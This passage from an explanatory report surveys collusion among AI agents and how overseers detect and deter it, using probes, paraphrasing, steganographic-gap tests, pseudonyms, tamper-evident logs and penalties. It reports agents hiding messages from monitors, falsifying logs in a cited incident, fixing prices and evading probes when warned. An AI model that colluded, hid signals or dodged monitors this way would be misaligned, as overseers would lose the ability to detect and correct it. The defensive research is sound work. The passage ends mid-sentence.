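Without advice, Claude often held back to avoid detection, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to act. Gemini's schemers reused distinctive terms, kept returning to one topic or suggested arrangements that needed two people, then watched who took up the idea. For example, a proposal that two people approve each change is sensible in a discussion of payment security. No ordinary colleague flagged anyone in any trial.

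Monitors did little better. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary agents, nine monitoring arrangements caught between 17% and 45% of the handshakes that Gemini made without advice. Telling monitors what kinds of signal to look for raised this range to 27–54%. A Gemini monitor that read the whole conversation afterwards caught 82% of the handshakes made with advice, but only 22% of those made without it.

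A second experiment suggests that monitors may understand a hint and still not act on it. One agent publicly invited another to join it in taking a third agent's money, and a "cop" could fine the inviter for the message. In their reasoning, the cops identified vague invitations as attempted collusion in 81–99% of cases, yet they imposed smaller fines for these than for direct invitations. When they held back, they cited the inviter's ability to deny the meaning. The invited agent needed less certainty than the cops to act, and usually joined in.

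An overseer could require less evidence for milder measures. A vague hint may not justify shutting an agent down, but it could justify a second review by a different agent. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that would lead to one unnecessary review for every 20 honest agents. The tests used older models in a short, artificial conversation, so the exact rates may not apply to today's agents. The schemers were also told to look for partners, so the results don't show how often agents would do so on their own.

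### Can an overseer close the channel?

An obvious countermeasure is to have another model paraphrase each message before delivery. When Dineen and colleagues did this to the final updates in their ten Sol games, the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But when they paraphrased from the first round in three new games, the agents learned to communicate anyway, finishing with accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. Testing a paraphraser only on agents that learned without it therefore overstates how well it works.

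Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so an agent can still hide information in its choice of what to say. For example, a reviewer with eight true comments to make can send three bits by choosing which to put first. Motwani and colleagues prove that even with an ideal paraphraser, an agent can hide as much information as its freedom to choose the meaning allows. Vague hints like those in the company chat would probably survive paraphrasing too, since they depend more on the topic than the wording.

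Rewriting messages also harms useful work. In Dineen and colleagues' games, some rewrites changed facts, for example by turning a statement that logs were available into one that somebody was reviewing them. In code review, a mistake like that could lead the coder to look for a fault that doesn't exist. Every rewrite also adds delay.

Narrower channels limit the damage more predictably. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), hidden capacity grows in proportion to

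n · H(X)

where n is the number of tokens in a message and H(X) is the uncertainty about each token, given the legitimate task. At two bits per token, a review of 200 tokens has room for roughly 400 hidden bits. A form with two verdicts and eight possible reasons has room for at most four.

Agents can still pass hidden information through a fixed format if it lets them choose between equivalent messages. In another experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the sender could only pick one of four accurate summaries of the same report. Pairs of Sol agents still learned to pass on the secret with 95% accuracy. To remove that choice, the overseer would have to allow only one message for each set of public facts. That might work for routine status reports, but a reviewer is much less useful if it can't describe an unexpected fault in its own words. Agents may also find another way to communicate, as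 OpenAI's did when they wrote messages in directory names in a package store.

Limiting memory looks more promising on this evidence, because the receiver's accuracy fell almost to chance without its history. The overseer would have to clear that history often, since the receiver reached about 96% accuracy with only the latest eight rounds. Clearing everything would also erase what the agents have legitimately learned about each other's work, so a coding agent might repeat mistakes that the reviewer had already explained.

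An overseer who knows the secret can also record it next to each message and check whether the wording predicts it. In the experiment with four summaries, Dineen and colleagues worked out the code from the final messages and the true values. They could then decode messages from the fourth round more accurately than the receiver had at the time. These agents had no private key, and a proper one would defeat this test.

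Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring how much a message helps its receiver. The overseer gives the same message to a "sentinel", a trusted agent that is as capable as the receiver but doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is then

gap = (receiver's improvement from the message) − (sentinel's improvement from the message)

In the security game, Sol's updates raised the receiver's accuracy from the 25% expected by chance to 98.8%. If the same receiver without its history serves as the sentinel, its accuracy rises only to 26.2%. The receiver's gain is 72.6 percentage points larger than the sentinel's, so almost all the useful information about the secret in the updates was hidden from an outsider. Comparing accuracy in this way can reveal hidden communication even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, because the receiver has to act on the information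 for the agents to benefit from colluding.

But the overseer has to measure the right thing. A sentinel that checks only whether messages help agents write better code will miss a signal about whose faults to ignore. Honest partners may also show a gap, because people and agents who work together for a long time develop a shorthand that newcomers can't follow.

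## Can a model's internal activations reveal a colluder?

A model's internal activations can reveal that somebody has told an agent to collude, but researchers have had much less success using them to tell whether the agent decided to collude. Activations are worth examining because an agent's text may contain no evidence. An agent can hide a message in ordinary wording or leave a plan out of its written reasoning, but it still has to compute what it writes, and those computations may carry a trace of the plan.

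### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a particular property in a model's activations. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, each list has 5,120 numbers. To build a probe for collusion, researchers record these lists from agents that are colluding and from agents that are honest. They then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separate the two groups. An agent's score is the weighted sum

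s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

where the z's are the agent's d activations, rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the w's are the weights. If there were only three activations, with values 1.2, −0.5 and 2.0, and the weights were 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the score would be 0.72 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.32. Researchers often rescale the scores too, so that a score of 3 means three standard deviations above a typical honest message.

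A probe learns whatever separates colluders from honest agents in its training data, which may not be the collusion itself. If every colluder has a secret instruction and no honest agent has one, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction.

Researchers report a probe's accuracy in two main ways. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of real cases the probe catches when it wrongly flags one innocent case in a hundred. Recall at 1% false alarms is more useful to an overseer, because a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most real cases when false alarms have to be rare.

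### Combining the scores of several agents

One high score may just mean that an agent is unusual, so researchers also look at the pattern across the group. Rose and colleagues tested five techniques:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score of any agent.
- Deception Split takes the average of the two highest scores and, in a group of four, subtracts the average of the other two.
- The Asymmetry Probe feeds four summary figures (the variance, the range, the average and the Deception Split) into a second classifier.
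- Sorted Concatenation arranges the agents by score, joins their complete lists of activations together and gives a compressed version to a second classifier.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents are colluding, which an overseer would rarely know. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid this assumption with a scan statistic, a method that statisticians first developed to find unusual regions on a map. It compares every possible group of suspects C with the remaining agents:

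S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

|C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents in each group. The denominator grows when either group is small, because an average over one or two agents is less reliable.

Suppose five agents score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The results are:

- First agent only: (3 − 0.75) / √(1 + 1/4) = 2.01
- First two agents: (3 − 0) / √(1/2 + 1/3) = 3.29
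- First three agents: (2 − 0) / √(1/3 + 1/2) = 2.19
- First four agents: (1.5 − 0) / √(1/4 + 1) = 1.34

The scan therefore picks the first two agents. Five agents can form 30 groups that leave at least one agent out, but the best group of any given size always consists of the highest scorers, so the monitor has to check only four groups, one of each size. It raises an alarm if the largest result exceeds a threshold that the overseer set using honest conversations.

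### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues published NARCBench, a set of tests for collusion detectors, in April 2026. Each test involves four agents, two of which have secret instructions to collude and a private channel in which to plan. The researchers also run each test with four honest agents. There are three tiers:

- Core has 50 scenarios in which a committee discusses two options and votes. In one, two members of a hospital committee have to steer a liver transplant to the patient that the hospital's biggest donor prefers.
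- Transfer has six other kinds of task. In the code-review task, one agent submits code with a deliberate security flaw and its partner writes a thorough-looking review that mentions only cosmetic problems.
- Stego is a game of blackjack. One agent counts cards and tells its partner when to bet heavily, using a code that the pair invents before each game. One pair used questions for a bad count and enthusiastic remarks for a good one.

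The researchers trained the probe only on Core. For Core itself, they tested it on subject areas that they had left out of the training. These are the AUROCs they first published for Qwen3-32B:

| Technique | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Deception Split | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
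| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The techniques' scores, averaged over the six Transfer tasks and Stego, ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. Activation Alignment did badly on Transfer because collusion made the agents' activations more alike in some tasks and less alike in others.

A later version of the study covers four models. The best technique for each model scored between 0.72 and 0.93 on Transfer, and detection was generally better in larger models. But at a 1% false alarm rate, even the best technique on the best model caught only 38% of the collusive runs in Transfer. That figure is rough because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of almost 3%. Detection was also harder in larger groups of agents. When two agents out of eight colluded, no technique scored above 0.64 on Transfer.

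The probes did best against hidden messages in the blackjack games, where text monitors struggled. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes project co-lead Carissa Cullen as saying that even Claude Sonnet 5 did not produce useful results when it read the table talk. That was true when the researchers didn't tell the model what to look for, since it flagged all 40 games, half of which were honest. With a description of card counting, it caught 19 of the 20 collusive games but wrongly flagged nine honest ones. When the researchers also gave it examples of card counting, it classified every game correctly. With examples from Core instead, which the probes had been trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 with no false alarms. The probes' advantage was therefore that they didn't require advance information about the kind of collusion.

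But the card counters had read in their prompts that they were secretly part of a team, and the honest players had not. Rose and colleagues tried to guard against this kind of problem by varying the wording of the instructions, giving some honest agents forceful personalities, and making the final request identical for all four agents. Even with these precautions, the colluders had still read the secret instruction, and a model's activations depend on everything it has read so far.

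### Looking for agents that are not normal

Another approach needs no examples of misconduct. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe AcMAS, which averages the activations of agents known to be behaving normally and flags any agent that is too far from this average. If h is an agent's activations and μ is the normal average, the distance is

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The system flags an agent when δ exceeds 0.12. It can then push the agent's activations back towards the average and have the agent write its answer again.

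AcMAS reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 and wrongly flagged 4–7% of normal agents. About 50 normal examples were enough to compute the average. The checks added about 0.2% to the time the model took to write, so this kind of monitoring takes far less computation than having another AI read every transcript.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on attacks in which an outsider planted false information in an agent's prompt, tools or memory. They did not test it on agents that chose to cooperate against their overseer. The compromised agents had also read something the normal agents had not, so these results leave open the same question as NARCBench's.

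### Adding agents that refuse

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether such detectors respond to an agent's decision or only to its instructions. They simulated 2,500 committee discussions based on the Core scenarios and 1,476 code reviews. In the code reviews, a board of agents decides whether to merge a change that contains a flaw, such as a password written into the code. Colluders have a private reason to approve the change and a cover story that sounds like sensible engineering. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the NARCBench table.

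The main addition was a group of refusers. A refuser gets the same secret instruction and private invitation as a colluder, plus a note that it has decided not to take part. It turns its partners down in the private channel. Other agents coordinate privately for an honest purpose, or openly state a preference for the option colluders would want. A detector that responds only to private messages, or only to support for that option, will wrongly flag some of these agents.

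The results exposed three problems with the way researchers had been testing collusion detectors.

### The vote gives away the answer

NARCBench scores its committee discussions after the vote and counts a run as collusive only if both colluders voted for their target. Votes for the target therefore appear in every collusive run but rarely in honest ones. Mohsin and Rahman found that simply flagging any discussion with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations, but detected nothing before the vote.

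AI judges that read the discussions also did better after the vote, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.67 before it. An overseer would usually want the warning before the vote, while there is still time to prevent the harm, so Mohsin and Rahman scored all their other tests at that point. They also counted every attempt to collude, including those that failed. Only 412 of the 1,000 committee attempts succeeded.

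### The probe may only detect the instruction

A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not tell colluders from refusers (its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt the detection part of AcMAS, whose code is not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents with no special instructions. Both detectors mostly identified which agents had received a secret instruction.

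The obvious remedy is to include refusers among the honest examples when training the probe. This seemed to work very well. The new probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, and before the vote it detected 86% of committee attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. Applying the scan statistic to the probe's scores also identified the exact group of colluders almost every time.

However, a refuser's prompt also contains the note about its refusal, so a probe can separate the two groups by checking for an instruction without a note. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the text and ran each agent's public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

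The drop was smaller in code review, where the AUROC without the instruction was 0.75, and with two larger models, where it was 0.77 and 0.80. The instruction therefore accounts for most of the signal but not all of it. Some of the drop may occur because the probe was trained on complete prompts and tested on texts with a part missing. That doesn't explain the whole drop, because another probe, trained on agents' own choices, kept more of its accuracy after the same cut.

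Agents that ignored their instructions provide further evidence. When colluders made no private deal and didn't vote for the target, the probe still flagged 59% of discussions, compared with 90% when they followed their instructions. In live tests, it usually raised the alarm in the same round the instruction arrived.

In the code-review example, such a probe could flag a reviewer that was about to refuse a request to approve bad code. The overseer would learn about the request, which is useful, but might blame an honest agent.

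### Text monitors had little to find

Studies often present probes as better than monitors that read the conversation. Such monitors had little to detect in 57% of the committee attempts and 52% of the code review attempts, because no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman estimated how well a monitor could do from the public arguments alone. They had a different model label which option each message supported, and checked a sample of the labels against three people's judgement. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of committee attempts, compared with 86% for the probe trained with refusers. When no colluder had argued for the target, the classifier caught none of the attempts and the probe caught 77%.

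The probe had access to the effects of a secret instruction, which the text monitors could not see, so the comparison doesn't show that the probe is better at interpreting evidence. The silent attempts were also less dangerous, since they made up only 19% of successful attempts.

### Is the decision there at all?

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the secret instruction and telling them they could choose whether to take part. Of these agents, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused. All of them had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups could not rely on the presence of the instruction.

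This decision probe did find a signal. It separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98, although they could also differ in what they had written to their partners in private. A stricter test used the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction and private messages removed. The decision probe scored 0.73, so the activations contain some information about the choice. The two probes compare as follows on the committee task:

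| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, AUROC | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same with the instruction removed, AUROC | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The decision probe is still a weak detector. It caught only 19% of attempts at first, and 45% after the researchers added several kinds of honest agent to its training data. Its worst mistakes were on agents that had privately agreed to do something honest. This suggests that it partly detects agreement rather than collusion, and most agreement between a coder and a reviewer is harmless. Training on more examples of agents choosing to collude didn't help. In one version, recall was 32% with 214 such examples and 30% with all 1,802.

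### A goal trained into the weights

An agent may also have learned to collude in training, without being instructed to. To simulate this, Mohsin and Rahman collected replies from agents that had been told to collude and had tried to, whether or not they succeeded. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned some agents on these replies. They fine-tuned others on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. All the fine-tuned agents then received the same honest prompt.

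Agents trained to collude voted for the target 96% of the time, while agents trained to be honest never did. The probe trained with refusers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, although its training data included no fine-tuned agents. Its AUROC was almost as high (0.991) on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public.

To do this, the probe must respond to more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it mostly detects a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not rejected, wherever the goal came from. Consistent with this, erasing the probe's direction from the colluders' activations reduced the rate of successful collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction made little difference. But adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

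Writing style could also explain the 0.995. The collusive replies may have had a distinctive style, and fine-tuning on them may have left a trace of it in the weights. The test also covered only ten scenarios. The result is less useful in practice because the alarm threshold didn't carry over to the fine-tuned agents. The probe flagged every discussion with collusive agents, but also 21% of those with honestly trained agents and 28% of those with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms in this test but caught only 14% of the collusive discussions.

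### Collusion that nobody planned

In all of these tests, the idea of colluding came from the researchers. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes in an environment where two agents have to check each other's work but a software fault keeps them from seeing enough of it. The agents sometimes approved the work anyway. The best technique reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five did no better than chance. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than chance on episodes from the study that introduced this environment.

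It is unclear whether text monitors would do better in such cases. On those episodes, a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89, which Mohsin and Rahman attribute to the agents colluding openly. But in Rose and colleagues' own runs, the agents hardly ever put their coordination into words, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just misjudged the work. If the agents had misjudged it, a probe could not have detected a decision to collude, because they hadn't made one.

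Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate the sharing of solutions in the Hugging Face incident, using an open-weight OpenAI model. Only four agents posted a solution in 1,152 runs, too few for a proper test.

Agents might also learn to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, recall fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, it fell to 55%. Most of this loss came from a general drop in scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. These agents were only following a prompt. Agents trained against a probe might hide much better, but neither study tested them.

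### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is collusive, as in the earlier example about monitoring written reasoning, and that the overseer uses the decision probe, with a recall of 45% at 1% false alarms. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are collusive and the probe catches 45 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 innocent episodes, or 999. The share of alarms that are right is

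45 / (45 + 999) ≈ 4%

The overseer would have to investigate about 23 alarms to find one real case. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decision probe catches only 24% of attempts, but about 19% of its alarms would point to real cases.

The actual rate of false alarms may also differ from the one the overseer chose. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe trained with refusers from committees to code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%, and 4% in the other direction. An overseer can correct this by resetting the threshold using only honest episodes from the new task.

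Even with these error rates, a probe could pick out episodes for a closer look. In the example, the overseer would read about 1,000 episodes instead of 100,000 and find almost half of the collusion.

### Who can use a probe?

A model's developer can run probes on it, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. Companies that rent a model normally can't, but Rose and colleagues point out that the developer could run the probes for them.

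The techniques that compare agents need scores from all of them, so if the agents run on different developers' models, the developers would have to share their scores. Each model also needs its own probe, since the same position in the list of activations means different things in different models. Xu and colleagues likewise compute a separate normal average for each model.

Many overseers who can record activations can also read the agents' prompts, so they don't need a probe to find a secret instruction written there. Mohsin and Rahman therefore expect probes to be most useful when the goal came from somewhere the overseer isn't looking, such as training or an attacker's message. In code review, for example, somebody could hide a request in a file that the AI reviewer opens, asking it to approve agent 7's changes. The reviewer's scaffold would show nothing suspicious, but the reviewer's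 activations might still change when it read the file.

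## How could transparency be arranged to prevent collusion?

To prevent collusion, an overseer needs to see more of the agents while letting them see less of one another. In code review, the company could record everything both agents write and compute, but show the reviewer only the change it has to judge. Most methods for this one-way transparency come from human markets or small simulations. Agents that know little about one another may also do their legitimate work less well.

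### Hiding agents from one another

Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so they can't form lasting partnerships. The overseer still has to know which agent did what. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends a permanent identifier for every running copy, so that investigators can tell identical agents apart. An overseer could do both by keeping a private table that matches pseudonyms to identifiers. The reviewer would see one change submitted by "author 4182" today and another by "author 977" tomorrow, and only the overseer would know that agent 7 submitted both.

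Idowu and colleagues also suggest delaying agents' feedback or giving them only totals. This makes betrayal harder to notice, and an agreement between agents that meet repeatedly lasts only if they can notice betrayal. Suppose the coder and the reviewer play their Prisoner's Dilemma again and again, and each stays silent until it learns that the other has reported it. After that, both always report. Let δ be the chance that they meet again after each round, and ρ the chance that a betrayal comes to light. The expected totals are:

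Always silent: 2 / (1 − δ)

Report once, then return to silence if unnoticed: 3 + δ(1 − ρ) × 2 / (1 − δ)

Silence is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2ρ)

If every betrayal comes to light, the agents can stay silent as long as the chance of meeting again is at least one in three. If only one betrayal in ten comes to light, that chance must be at least five in six. Changing the agents' partners lowers the chance of meeting again (δ), and keeping reports confidential lowers the share of betrayals that come to light (ρ).

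A pricing experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* fits this reasoning. Two agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. When one of them had less access to its rival's past prices, the figure fell to 7%.

That experiment hid information about actions. The evidence for hiding identities is weaker, because Kaushik and colleagues found that some models could identify a willing partner through ordinary-looking conversation. Agents that collude because they expect to reason alike can do so without seeing each other's code. Pseudonyms also prevent an honest reviewer from learning that a particular author's changes need extra care.

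### Different models for worker and checker

Using different models is a common recommendation, but the kind of difference matters. The same pricing study compared several:

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar language models | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
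| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three similar language models | 36% |
| Four similar language models | 11% |
| Five similar language models | 3% |

Pairing language models of different sizes did little to prevent collusion, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language model with a different kind of algorithm worked much better, apparently because neither could interpret the other's signals. The nearest equivalent in code review is to add an ordinary program that runs fixed tests, since it can't respond to an offer to collude. The result for three sellers suggests that adding one more agent may not help.

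In a second experiment, using models from different developers did not reduce collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of models run competing firms and scored how far they divided the market between them, from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). With no rules against collusion, pairs using the same model averaged about 3.0 and pairs using models from different developers averaged about 3.2.

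Giving AI systems different goals may do more to prevent collusion than using different brands of AI. Telling the short-sighted seller in the table to care only about immediate profit was enough to halve the price increase. In the code-review example, the reviewer colludes because the overseer scores it on how quickly it clears its queue. Scoring it on the faults it finds would remove much of the reason to collude.

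Diversity also reduces shared mistakes, but only partly. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They add that companies whose agents deal with each other often buy from the same few developers, and can't tell that they share a developer unless an agreement requires them to disclose it. Under one-way transparency, the companies would disclose their developers to the overseer but not to the agents.

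### Separating infrastructure and protecting logs

An overseer could make it harder for agents to build a message board like the one in OpenAI's package store by giving each agent its own copy of the store, or by letting agents read from it but not write to it. Reid and colleagues also recommend a list of approved services for each agent. An agent should treat a web address from another agent as text and not follow it. In a demonstration they describe, the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and then take messages from an attacker through it.

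Agents can coordinate through shared files without sending messages. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several developers, one agent made up a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file named after it. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. These agents shared a mistake and weren't colluding, but colluding agents could use a file in the same way.

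Agents can't be completely isolated from each other, because a coder and a reviewer, for example, have to share the code. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents could also signal through the timing or order of their actions.

The overseer's log needs stricter protection than the agents' shared files. Agents may falsify the log if they can write to it, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, and may work out what the monitors look for if they can read it. A separate system should therefore record what the agents do, and the agents can keep their own working notes elsewhere. Idowu and colleagues also recommend that the team that trains the agents not set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

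To make tampering visible, the recording system can calculate a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that changes unpredictably if the data changes. Anyone who alters entry 50 changes every fingerprint from h₅₀ onward, and an overseer who has stored the latest fingerprint elsewhere will notice the mismatch. But this method protects only what the system has already recorded, and a false entry gets a valid fingerprint too. Reid and colleagues make the same point about companies that sign their own records. A signature commits a company to its account of what its agents did, but doesn't prove the account is true.

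### Paying agents to report

An overseer can also give agents a reason to expose one another. Idowu and colleagues propose leniency programmes modelled on those of competition authorities. The first agent to report a collusive arrangement and supply the logs escapes punishment, and later reporters get less leniency. The overseer could also add agents whose only task is to find collusion.

In the repeated game, suppose an agent that reports alone earns a reward b on top of its usual 3 points. Silence then requires

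δ ≥ (1 + b) / (1 + b + 2ρ)

A reward of 2 raises the minimum required chance of meeting again from one in three to three in five if every betrayal is discovered. If one betrayal in ten is discovered, the chance has to be at least 15 in 16.

If the reward for reporting is too large, agents could profit by colluding and taking turns reporting each other. Suppose two agents each gain 2 by colluding, then one reports for a reward of b and the other receives a penalty of S. Together they gain 4 + b − S, so they lose overall only if b is less than S − 4. With a penalty of 10, the reward has to stay below 6.

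Agents may also invent reports to hurt a competitor. An overseer can check its own log for a reported message, but a claim about what another agent intended is much harder to verify. Colluders may retaliate if they can identify who reported them. Agents that have drifted into collusion without any agreement, like the Q-learning sellers, may have nothing they could recognise and report.

Idowu and colleagues did not test these proposals. In the Google DeepMind mathematics experiment, some agents objected to cheating even though they were not rewarded for objecting, but nobody was monitoring the channel they used. Reading the reports that agents already make would be an easy first step.

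### How large must a penalty be?

Rewards work alongside penalties, which have to be larger when the overseer catches fewer colluders. If the overseer catches collusion with probability p and then imposes a penalty S, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give this condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ gain from colluding

In the game between the coder and the reviewer, colluding gains 2, so the penalty must exceed 2/p to make collusion a losing choice, where p is the probability of detection. The activation probe trained on agents' own decisions caught 45% of attempts, so the penalty would have to exceed 4.4. With the classifier that used only agents' public arguments, which caught 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 40, or 20 times the gain.

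False alarms raise these figures, because an honest agent sometimes pays the penalty too. If the overseer wrongly punishes honest agents with probability f, the condition becomes

(p − f)S > 2

Both detectors had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the penalty would have to exceed 4.5 with the first and 50 with the second. At a penalty of 50, an honest agent would lose an average of 0.5 per episode from false alarms, a quarter of what a colluder could gain. Investigating alarms before punishing anyone would reduce this loss but take more work.

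Penalties are also limited by what an agent has to lose. If the worst an overseer can do is cancel a score of 10, it has to catch at least 20% of collusion to deter it, even with no false alarms. This penalty can't deter an agent that thinks its score is already lost, an argument that recruiters used in the Hugging Face incident.

### What is a penalty for an AI?

Idowu and colleagues describe three kinds of penalty for AI agents: a lower reward or score, the loss of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion from the system.

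For an agent that is still learning, a lower reward directly changes its behaviour. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, Q-learning programs lost reward for pricing above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so a lower score can deter it only if it knows the rule and acts as if the score matters. Penalties during training can change the weights, but may teach the model to hide its collusion. Taking away a tool or excluding an agent works even if the agent is indifferent to its score, because it removes the opportunity to collude.

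The overseer also has to know whom to punish. Reid and colleagues note that harm sometimes comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Punishing the whole group would then punish agents that did nothing wrong.

Penalties that depend on an agent's history are harder to enforce when agents can be copied and renamed. A developer whose "Model A" has a bad record can change 1% of its weights and release it as "Model A.1", and nobody has agreed on how much a model must change to count as a new one. An operator can also restart an excluded agent under a new name. The penalties won't last if each new name starts with a clean record.

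Reid and colleagues conclude that an AI "is not sanctionable" and that each agent needs a named owner who answers for it. An agent can be copied and restarted under a new name, but a company can't easily do the same, so fining the owner avoids that problem. Fines may also correct a bad incentive, since a company usually profits when its agents fix prices, at its customers' expense. But owners will object to being fined for behaviour they didn't request and couldn't have predicted.

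### Written bans and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban on collusion with enforced penalties. Two agents ran firms that made the same two goods and repeatedly chose how much of each to produce. In the 2024 experiment they set out to replicate, the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Under competition, a firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and earn about 1,444 per round. If the firms divided the market perfectly, each would make 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, and earn 1,800.

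The researchers ran 90 games under each of three conditions:

- The agents had no rules against collusion.
- The agents' prompts contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market.
- An ordinary program checked the public market data and punished signs of collusion. It began with a warning, then fined firms 35%, 75% or 100% of their profit for the round, and could finally suspend them. Firms could earn relief by returning to competitive behaviour.

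| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban made almost no difference overall, though the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairs of models. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times.

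The size of the fines makes this result plausible. Perfect collusion would earn each firm about 356 more per round than competition, but the smallest fine on a profit of 1,800 would be 630. Colluding would therefore earn less than competing if the program caught it more than 56% of the time, which is realistic when the evidence is public.

But the experiment favoured enforcement in two ways. The program fined firms partly for specialising in one good and for dominating its market, and the collusion score measured the same two things. Agents under enforcement also received regular notices with advice on how to return to good standing, so better instructions may explain part of the improvement.

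The score also measures harm imperfectly. In the 2024 experiment, firms often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. This scores as severe collusion, yet the price would be lower than under competition (57.5 versus 63.3), and the firms would earn slightly less.

Written bans on collusion may sometimes work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion when they set prices. A ban's effect seems to depend on the task and the wording, so an overseer should test a ban before relying on it.

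Penalties can deter agents only if the agents know about them, so the rules have to be public. But agents that know the exact thresholds can collude just below them, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. An overseer could publish the rules and penalties while keeping the thresholds secret, and audit some agents at random.

### Proving which code is running

An overseer may need to check an agent whose owner wants to keep its code secret. A zero-knowledge proof can help, because it convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this small example, all results are remainders after division by 23. The prover has published the number 13 and claims to know a secret s such that 2ˢ = 13. (The secret is 7.)

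1. The prover picks a random number r, here 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge c, here 3.
3. The prover calculates r + cs = 25 and sends 3, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The checker confirms that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both give 8.

A prover who doesn't know s can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, and practical systems use numbers so large that a bluff has almost no chance of working. The checker learns nothing about s, because anyone could forge a record of the exchange without knowing s by choosing the challenge and the final answer first, then calculating a first message that fits them.

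Cryptographers have extended this idea to whole programs. The owner of the reviewing agent could publish a hash of its approved code and weights, then prove to the overseer that a program with this hash produced a particular verdict, without revealing the prompt or the weights. However, producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the program, so proofs for large models require a great deal of it.

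Hardware attestation is cheaper but requires trust in a chip. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip, and the check then works as follows:

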